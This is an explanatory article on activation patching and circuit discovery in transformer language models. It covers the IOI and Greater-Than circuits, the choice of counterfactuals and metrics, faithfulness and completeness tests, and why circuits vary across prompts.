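# Limitations of activation patching: prompt design, human choice of subgraphs, and second-order effects in transformer circuits

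## What does activation patching measure, and how is a circuit built from it?

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers run a language model on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state that the same part had on a different input, and measure how much the output changes. They treat the size of that change as the part's causal contribution. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Its other names include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Researchers use it mainly to find circuits, the small subgraphs of a network that carry out a behaviour, and most circuit discovery methods still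 build on it, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

### Residual stream, heads, MLP layers and logits

A GPT-style language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

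A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every component reads from it and adds something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones to get attention weights. The head then combines the value vectors from those positions according to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work within a single position, applying a nonlinear function to the vector and adding the result back. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so 144 heads in all.

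Components only add to the residual stream, so its final state is the sum of the input encoding and every component's output. The model computes the logits from that sum. A researcher can therefore replace one term with another, but this also changes the input to later components, because they read from the stream.

### Three runs and a score

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, who has already appeared twice. The researchers called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts for it from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these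 prompts, the model scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time.

To patch on this task, a researcher pairs the clean prompt with a counterfactual prompt in which the deciding information is different, for instance "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one person as the recipient. The experiment then takes three runs:

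1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher records the logits.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the counterfactual prompt and the researcher saves the output of every component.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the output saved from the counterfactual run. Everything after that head computes as usual from the altered residual stream.

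The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels the effect of anything that raises both logits equally, such as the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next.

Take some invented numbers. The clean run gives a logit difference of 4, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John" (softmax turns a gap of 4 into a ratio of e⁴). On the counterfactual prompt, which contains neither name, the difference is 0. With one head patched it is 3. The head scores the loss, 4 − 3 = 1, and as a share of the whole distance between the two prompts that is a quarter:

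$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{4-3}{4-0} = 0.25$$

The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and averages the results over many prompt pairs to see which heads matter.

The quarter is the head's share of the difference between these two prompts, not of the whole task. Patching doesn't measure whatever the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark. Using activations from the Italian version of the sentence instead identifies components that track the language, and may not affect the ones that recall the fact.

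### Noising, denoising and ablation

The example above is noising, in which the researcher puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run and looks for what restores the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scores denoising with the same denominator as above, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Noising is the current default for ranking components, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

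Noising and denoising often give different results, because noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. With random words as the counterfactual, noising finds both input words, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, whose clean output already contains the result of all the earlier steps. Restoring the head's clean output isn't enough, because the second word is still wrong.

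Redundant heads give the opposite result. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who only uses noising would conclude that neither head matters.

Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's information, and there are three common choices for what to put in its place:

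- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another prompt, which is the same operation as noising.

The replacement value affects how much information an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and they suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, replacing outputs with their average over prompts with three unrelated names. This keeps what is constant across the prompts (that a head outputs a name) and removes what varies (which name). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation is suitable if researchers want the IOI circuit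 to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that mechanism as given.

### From mediation analysis to paths

The method came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and gender bias as the outcome. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The total effect is the change in the ratio of "he" to "she" caused by this edit. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron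 to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at the value it takes with "nurse".

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used the idea to look for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. They added random noise to the encoding of a subject such as "The Space Needle", which damaged the model's prediction of "Seattle", and then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token was especially effective, with the MLP layers contributing most. Wang and colleagues then applied similar interventions to individual heads and the connections between them to explain the IOI behaviour from input to output.

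For that they needed something finer than patching whole components. When a researcher overwrites a head's output, every later component sees the change, and the score mixes all the routes by which the head can reach the logits. Two quite different heads can end up with the same score, one writing the answer straight into the output and the other only steering where a later head looks. Circuit researchers call the first kind of influence a direct effect on the logits and the second an indirect effect. (The words have shifted a little. For Vig and colleagues, everything that passes through the component is its indirect effect, whichever way it goes afterwards.)

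Separating the routes is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. An edge is the connection by which one component reads another's output. To patch an edge, the researcher replaces the sender's term in the sum that one particular receiver reads, and leaves it alone everywhere else. Path patching extends this to chosen routes. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, it takes four passes:

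1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sending head set to its counterfactual output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. The MLP layers recompute. Save what the receiver gets as input under these conditions.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver that saved input and letting everything after it compute normally.

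The freezing in the third pass blocks indirect routes through other heads. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the drop in logit difference is the sending head's direct effect. If the receiver is another head's query, the drop measures how much the sending head affects the output by changing where the receiving head attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) later generalised the technique to any set of paths from input to output. A researcher states which paths are important, feeds the counterfactual input to all the others, and checks how much the output changes.

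### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit in a transformer is a set of nodes (usually heads and MLP layers) and edges that is supposed to be responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI, which they traced by hand, working back from the logits. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that repeats, and outputs the one that is left.

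In the example prompt, the head groups do the following.

| Head group | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the record left by the previous-token heads, and supply the same signal by another route |
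| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read the signal from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little of the copying normally, and take it over when a researcher removes the name movers |

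The names of the groups are interpretations, and some are better supported than others. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues checked the weights. They measured how often a name would be among the top five output tokens if a head attended fully to it. The rate was above 95% for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they relied more on attention patterns, and they list further checks that they left out for lack of time.

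The circuit also contains no MLP layers. The authors left them running throughout, without intervening on them. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit of 26 heads is therefore an account of how information moves between positions, and it leaves out whatever the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness and completeness

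How would anyone know that a proposed circuit is the right one? The usual test is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the fully ablated model's, and 1 means that it equals the full model's. With the invented numbers from before, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.5 has a faithfulness of 3.5/4, or 0.875. Faithfulness can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the right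 answer's logit.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the two logit differences. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%. They did not subtract a baseline for the fully ablated model, so their figure equals the ratio above only if that baseline is zero. The ratio is still commonly used. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the distinction between living and non-living things, applies a version of it to models of up to four billion parameters and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

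A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that a reduced version of their own circuit, without any backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than their 26-head circuit did.

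They therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which asks whether the circuit contains every component that takes part. The test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and see whether the two still behave alike. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the full model, and the backslash means "without". In the example with two mechanisms, taking out the one that the circuit contains leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model carries on with the other, and the score is large.

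A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole head groups gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads to *K* one at a time to make the score as bad as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The best-known circuit in a language model is therefore incomplete by the strictest test the researchers used. The circuit did better when they checked minimality, which is whether each head in the circuit is needed. For every head, they found a setting in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

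### Three shortcomings

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) lists three shortcomings of finding circuits by causal intervention.

First, preparing the prompts takes work. Someone has to write the templates and construct the counterfactual dataset before any patching can begin. For IOI, that meant fifteen sentence frames, a list of 100 first names, and hand-made lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object had to be a single token in GPT-2 so that positions would line up across prompts.

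Patching gives each component a score, but isolating the important subgraph, or circuit, from those scores takes human inspection and knowledge of the domain. For example, Wang and colleagues counted a head as one of the eight backup name movers if it belonged to no other group and its effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

The remaining shortcoming is in the measurement itself, because intervening on one component can change how later components behave. Ferrando and colleagues call this a second-order effect. In some settings, the later components make up for part of the damage, which is known as self-repair. In the worked example, the logit difference fell from 4 to 3, so the head scored 1. That could be the head's whole contribution, or the head could have contributed 2 and a later head, reading the altered residual stream, could have restored 1.

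## What must a researcher decide when designing prompts and counterfactuals?

Before patching, a researcher has to represent the behaviour with pairs of prompts and a metric computed from the model's output. This involves half a dozen choices, each of which limits what the experiment can show.

### A short answer that someone can check

The score usually comes from the logits at the end of the prompt, so the behaviour has to show up in the next token, and the researcher has to know which tokens would be right. IOI meets both requirements because the answer is one of two names. So does Greater-Than, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien built for GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32.

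Other behaviours fit this format only if the researcher adapts the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds a list of permitted answers to the prompt "Rome is the capital of", so that the next token differs clearly between the Rome and Paris versions. This makes the measurement cleaner, but the model now chooses from a list and may recall the fact differently without one.

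Researchers mostly exclude tasks with long, open-ended answers when they design prompts and counterfactuals. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with sixteen built-in tasks, fifteen of which support circuit discovery. The exception is IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, because its prompts have no natural counterpart to patch from.

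Researchers can apply patching to longer text if they don't require a single right answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports patching on written-out reasoning in two models, from the Gemma and DeepSeek families. The two prompts could differ in length, so the experimenters matched positions in the response instead. They used KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions, to measure how much of the gap between the prompt conditions a patch closes. Patching two chosen sets of tokens together closed 16.2% of the gap in one model and 19.3% in the other. This was well above the result for the same number of random tokens, but more than four-fifths of the gap remained.

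### A template that the model can complete

The researcher must next decide on a sentence frame. GPT-2 small is weak at mathematics, so Hanna and colleagues chose a simple one. It contains a noun that can have a duration ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage"), a start year, and the first two digits of the end year. They used 120 nouns and start years from 1102 to 1798. Before looking for a circuit, they ran 10,000 prompts to check that the model can do the task. On average, it gave 81.7 percentage points more probability to endings that put the end year after the start year than to all other endings.

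A template that suits one model may be useless for another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tried Greater-Than on Llama-3-8B, a much more capable model, and measured an accuracy of 0%. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. The prompt ends after two digits, where the model has presumably never had to continue a year, and it produces blank space instead.

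If a researcher uses several templates, the fifth token may be a verb in one and a noun in another, and averaging over both would mix information about grammar with information about the names. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the averages for their mean ablation separately for each template. Testing whether a circuit carries over to phrasings outside the chosen templates requires further experiments.

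### One token per slot

Researchers fill the slots with single tokens, as with the names in IOI, so that token positions line up across prompts. A two-token name in place of "Mary" would shift every later token by one position.

This excludes mostly the rarer names, but it excludes the more common years. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps frequent strings together, so multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century are single tokens, while less common years split into two halves. "17" followed by "00" never appears in ordinary tokenized text, because "1700" is always one token. Hanna and colleagues removed all such single-token years. They also removed the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending. Zhang and Nanda limited the numbers in their addition and subtraction prompts to 250 or less, because larger numbers break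 into several tokens.

The practice hasn't changed much. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied how models pick up an abstract rule from examples in the prompt. She drew words from a list of 72,000, kept only those that are single tokens and don't merge with the separator between words, and checked that every prompt had the expected length.

### What the counterfactual changes and what it keeps

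Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the counterfactual essentially defines the task. It uses two counterfactuals, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

The IOI task shows how much the choice of counterfactual matters. The clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can reasonably be altered in at least three ways.

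| Counterfactual | Names in order | Right answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Clean prompt) | Mary, John, John | Mary | |
| Change which name repeats | Mary, John, Mary | John | Both names, their order, and the fact that one repeats |
| Swap the two names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | The fact that a name repeats, and the place of the repeated name |
| Three new names (ABC) | Anna, Peter, Susan | None | The grammar, and the fact that a name should come next |

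If a researcher swaps the names throughout a prompt, the second name is still the one that repeats, so a head that only encodes the position of the repeated name has the same output in both prompts and scores zero. Wang and colleagues found this effect in the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they patched in activations from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. With activations from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the figure was less than 8%. A researcher who had tried only the second kind of sentence would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

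The ABC prompts remove the repetition, so patching with them does expose the model's detection of it. Wang and colleagues used them for mean ablation because every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, and averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that some name repeats. The ABC prompts leave intact the computation that parses the sentence and predicts a name as the next word. They also change several things at once, so you can't tell from a high score whether a head carries a name's identity, its position or the fact that it repeats.

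Even the choice of which names to alter in the same sentence can change the list of heads. Zhang and Nanda used denoising and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but just one of the three name movers. They then replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" as it was. Now they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, and no other heads. This makes sense given the prompts. A prompt without "Mary" in it can't produce "Mary" because a head attends somewhere else, so only heads that write the name itself can bring it back. (Rankings also shift through interaction effects, which depend on the state of the rest of the model.)

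Wessel deliberately used the same fact. In her prompts, lines of three words follow either the pattern ABA, where the third word repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. By changing the rule but keeping the answer word, she identified the heads that turn words into abstract variables and the heads that continue the pattern. She identified the heads that retrieve the word at the end by keeping the rule and changing the answer word.

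Some tasks have no obvious counterfactual prompt. Haklay and colleagues studied gender bias with four types of sentence, in which "she" refers to a doctor or a nurse and either profession can fit or go against the stereotype. Pairing any two types would have isolated only part of how the model links a pronoun to a person, so the researchers instead used mean ablation over sixteen examples of all four types.

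Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with narrow changes to find out what each component tracks, then confirming the finished circuit with a broad change that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. But the choice of counterfactual doesn't always matter much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four counterfactuals, including masking and substitution with similar amino acids, for a model of protein sequences that detects repeated segments. The circuits differed in size, but the underlying mechanism changed less. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and all four counterfactuals tested the same question.

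### Greater-Than: 01 or 00?

Hanna and colleagues made their counterfactuals by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours endings above 32 will then favour endings above 01, including years that are too early. With these prompts they found a circuit of four late MLP layers and a few attention heads that attend to the start year. When they ran everything outside the circuit on the 01 prompt, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

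Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, objected that 01 doesn't remove the task. The model still has to do greater-than reasoning after 1701, because 1700 would be wrong, whereas after 1700 any two digits will do. They tested this with a method that traces, without patching, how much each component contributes to a prediction, and counted how often each attention head took part. All the heads that were important on the original prompts were important again with 01, but with 00 the pattern changed and the greater-than heads became less important. They concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast that a person chose.

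The result supports part of this, because it shows that the heads keep working on the 01 prompts. It doesn't show that patching with 01 misses them, and Hanna and colleagues had used it to find them. Patching detects differences in what a head writes. A head that passes on the start year writes something different for 32 than for 01, even though it is active both times. Patching with 01 can, however, miss a component that does the same thing whatever the start year is, such as one that only sets up the comparison.

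The alternative also has a problem, because "1700" is a single token. A 00 prompt is therefore either one token shorter than its partner or contains a token sequence that doesn't occur in normal text. This difference could account for some of the change that Ferrando and Voita saw. The rule of one token per slot had also excluded 00 for this reason, before anyone considered which contrast was better.

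### Random noise or another prompt

For a while researchers had a way around writing counterfactuals, which was to add random noise to the encoding of the important words, as Meng and colleagues did in their search for stored facts. Noise needs no matching word of the right length. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement, where a similar word takes the place of the original, and the conclusions changed in several cases:

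- On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16. With 145 pairs of matched prompts the peak was hardly visible. Across settings it was two to five times higher with noise.
- On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it was token replacement that gave the sharper peak, by up to four times. On multiplication the two nearly agreed.
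- On Greater-Than, the two methods picked out mostly different heads. The ones from token replacement fitted earlier work, and the ones from noise largely didn't.
- On IOI, noise made one of the duplicate-token heads look harmful, although it helps with the task.

The second case means that noise doesn't simply exaggerate effects. Zhang and Nanda suspected that it puts the model in a state unlike anything in its training, and they found some evidence for this in IOI. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise was added to the second "John", their attention to the two names was nearly even, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the entire logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise, which suggests that the noise had also damaged something later in the model.

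They recommended token replacement wherever suitable words exist. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote a year later that noise had fallen out of use.

### The output metric

The same paper compared two metrics for the output, the probability of the right answer and the logit difference. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide negative components. In the IOI experiment with token replacement, the probability of "Mary" in the counterfactual run was only 0.03. A head could lower it by no more than that, and one of the two negative name movers failed to stand out. With ABC prompts the probability was 0.0005, and neither stood out. Both were still visible with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

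The metric also affected the evidence for Meng and colleagues' well-known claim that models recall facts at the last token of the subject. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found 4.33 times as much effect there as at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times as much when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when noise was combined with logit difference.

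Components add to the logits, and probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They trust logit difference most, but the model in the counterfactual run is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that merely breaks something will lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They suggest checking the two answers' logits separately.

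Logit difference also needs one right and one wrong answer. The Greater-Than task has dozens of each, so Hanna and colleagues added up the probability of all endings above the start year and subtracted the probability of the rest. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score on this measure. They therefore also used a second one, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before, which shows whether the output depends on the prompt. KL divergence doesn't require specifying answers, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

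### Keeping the prompts that the model gets right

Researchers commonly discard prompts on which the model fails, because there is no correct behaviour to break or restore. For IOI, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. On one version of the dataset, GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of prompts correctly and Llama-3-8B answered 71.7%, so this filter removed more than a quarter of the prompts for Llama. For gender bias, they instead kept the prompts on which the model gave the biased answer, since the bias was the behaviour they wanted to explain.

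Filtering for correct answers matters most when the model is just beginning to succeed at a task. Wessel wanted to track a circuit as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to ten. Earlier work on that circuit had kept only pairs where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.9. With fewer than four examples, two of her three models rarely reached that level even when they were right, so she kept every pair where the model ranked the right answer first. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, was right on only 17% of the ABA prompts with one example. The circuit found there describes how the model handles those prompts and may not describe what it does on the other 83%. On a related task with letter sequences, one condition had no usable pairs with one example and four with two examples.

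### Prompts of unequal length

Ordinary text doesn't come in equal lengths, and most automatic methods have dealt with this by ignoring position. They give each edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues showed what goes wrong, using edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of patching an edge without doing it:

$$g(e) = (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M$$

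Here $z_u$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the sending component's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiving component's input. The formula multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the metric's sensitivity to that change.

Summing these scores over positions misleads in two ways. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops out of the circuit, even though no other edge matters as much. An edge that scores 2 at a single position also ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions. To see how often cancellation happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings by the same method on different samples of prompts. The second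 problem changed the ranking by about as much.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores every edge separately at each position. It also covers connections between positions, whereas the formula above only applies when sender and receiver are at the same token. For these connections, the method computes what an attention head would output if one query, key or value vector came from the counterfactual prompt, then multiplies the change in output by the gradient at the head's output. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits were as faithful as the usual ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

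This works directly when all prompts have the same length. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both carry the label "subject" and count as one position. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all token-level edges between them, averaged over prompts. Scores can therefore still cancel within a span, and they depend on where the boundaries are.

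The spans also have to come in the same order in every prompt. In IOI the correct name sometimes comes first and sometimes second, so the researchers had to split the task into two datasets and find a circuit for each.

A language model can draw up the schema. In the researchers' pipeline, it reads three samples of five prompts, proposes a schema for each sample and merges the three into one. A language model then labels every prompt. The researchers accepted a run if at least 90% of the prompts had all the spans in the right order and each token in exactly one span. Of the three models they tried, all from 2024, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet met this standard.

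Given only the text, the language model put all four digits of the start year into one span, which hides the distinction that Greater-Than depends on. When the researchers also gave it a mask showing which tokens most influenced the output of the model under study, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does. Circuits from the masked schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and slightly more faithful for IOI in Llama-3-8B, where the human schema came from work on GPT-2. There is no agreed standard for a good schema, so faithfulness is the main way to judge one.

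### What tools and controls take over

CircuitKIT automates much of the remaining work for people who already have a dataset. The user writes a template with placeholders for the columns of a table, and the library fills it in row by row to make clean and counterfactual prompts. By default it drops pairs whose lengths don't match, but it can instead pad the counterfactual prompt with neutral tokens or skip length matching. Before any circuit discovery, the library checks, among other things, whether the answer is a single token, whether the model is right often enough, and whether the two prompts give a clear logit difference. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red.

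If a researcher has no counterfactuals, the library can generate them by swapping a named entity for another of the same type, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or reversing who did what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, both of which keep the answer the same. These two strategies are meant for testing whether a finished circuit is robust. They can't help find a circuit, because attribution needs a pair of prompts with different answers.

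Benchmarks fix the choice of counterfactual so that results can be compared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one such benchmark, MIB by Mueller and colleagues, which provides a fixed counterfactual for every prompt.

Control prompts help with a different worry, which is that a patch works for a reason other than the one proposed. Wessel took activations from prompts with ten examples and put them into prompts with one. In Gemma 2-2B, patching all the circuit's heads raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 17% to 88%. But the patch might simply have carried the answer word across, or overwriting that many heads might have an effect whichever heads they are. She used two controls:

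- The shuffled-token donor is a prompt with the same rule but entirely different words, so it has no answer word to pass on. She used it on the heads that continue the pattern. Patching these from a matching donor gave 71% in Gemma, and from a shuffled donor 54%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on the words. In Llama 3.1-8B both donors gave 83%.
- The random-head control patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit. In Gemma this lowered accuracy to 9%. In Llama it raised it from 60% to 67%, so part of the improvement to 95% from patching the circuit there may have nothing to do with those particular heads.

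Neither control tests whether the prompt pairs suit the researcher's question. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the difference between the two prompts, which words play the same role across prompts, and what to measure. CircuitKIT will swap an entity or reverse the roles in a sentence, but the user has to know which of these changes matters for the task. Its checks wouldn't have settled the argument over Greater-Than either. A prompt with 1732 and one with 1701 have the same length, and the model gives clearly different answers to them, but none of the checks tests whether the model is still comparing years in both.

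## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold for other prompts?

Papers usually name circuits after tasks, such as the IOI circuit or the Greater-Than circuit. The name implies that the subgraph carries out the task whatever the sentence, but researchers find it on particular prompts, usually from a few templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation:

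- Resampling variance: the circuit changes when a researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance: the circuit changes when a researcher puts the same task into a different template.
- Sample-wise variance: a circuit that is faithful on average does badly on some individual prompts.

To compare two circuits, researchers usually use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

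$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33, even though each contains half of the other. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is 0.5. Larger circuits also score higher by chance. Two random sets that each hold a share *p* of the model's edges have an index of about *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 0.03 if each holds 5% of the edges and 0.33 if each holds half.

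### New prompts from the same template

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating from samples. The patching score *S* of an edge *e* depends on the clean prompt *x* and the counterfactual *x′*. Researchers want its average over all prompt pairs that could represent the task:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\,[S(e,x,x')]$$

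They only have the average over a finite dataset, and they keep the edges for which this estimate is high enough.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact score of every edge on every prompt, and each edge's score varied a lot between prompts. Fast methods that estimate scores from gradients add further errors. Selecting edges then amplifies small differences. If the cut-off is 0.10, an edge that scores 0.11 on one sample and 0.09 on the next appears in only one of the two circuits.

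The researchers repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets, on paraphrased prompts, with different amounts of noise as the counterfactual, and with different ways of averaging the scores. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which a model should continue "The books on the table" with a plural verb. Almost every kind of change produced very different circuits. The researchers recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how stable a circuit is.

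Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. A common one is EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which takes the same steps but weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^{K}-a^{0})\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^{k})$$

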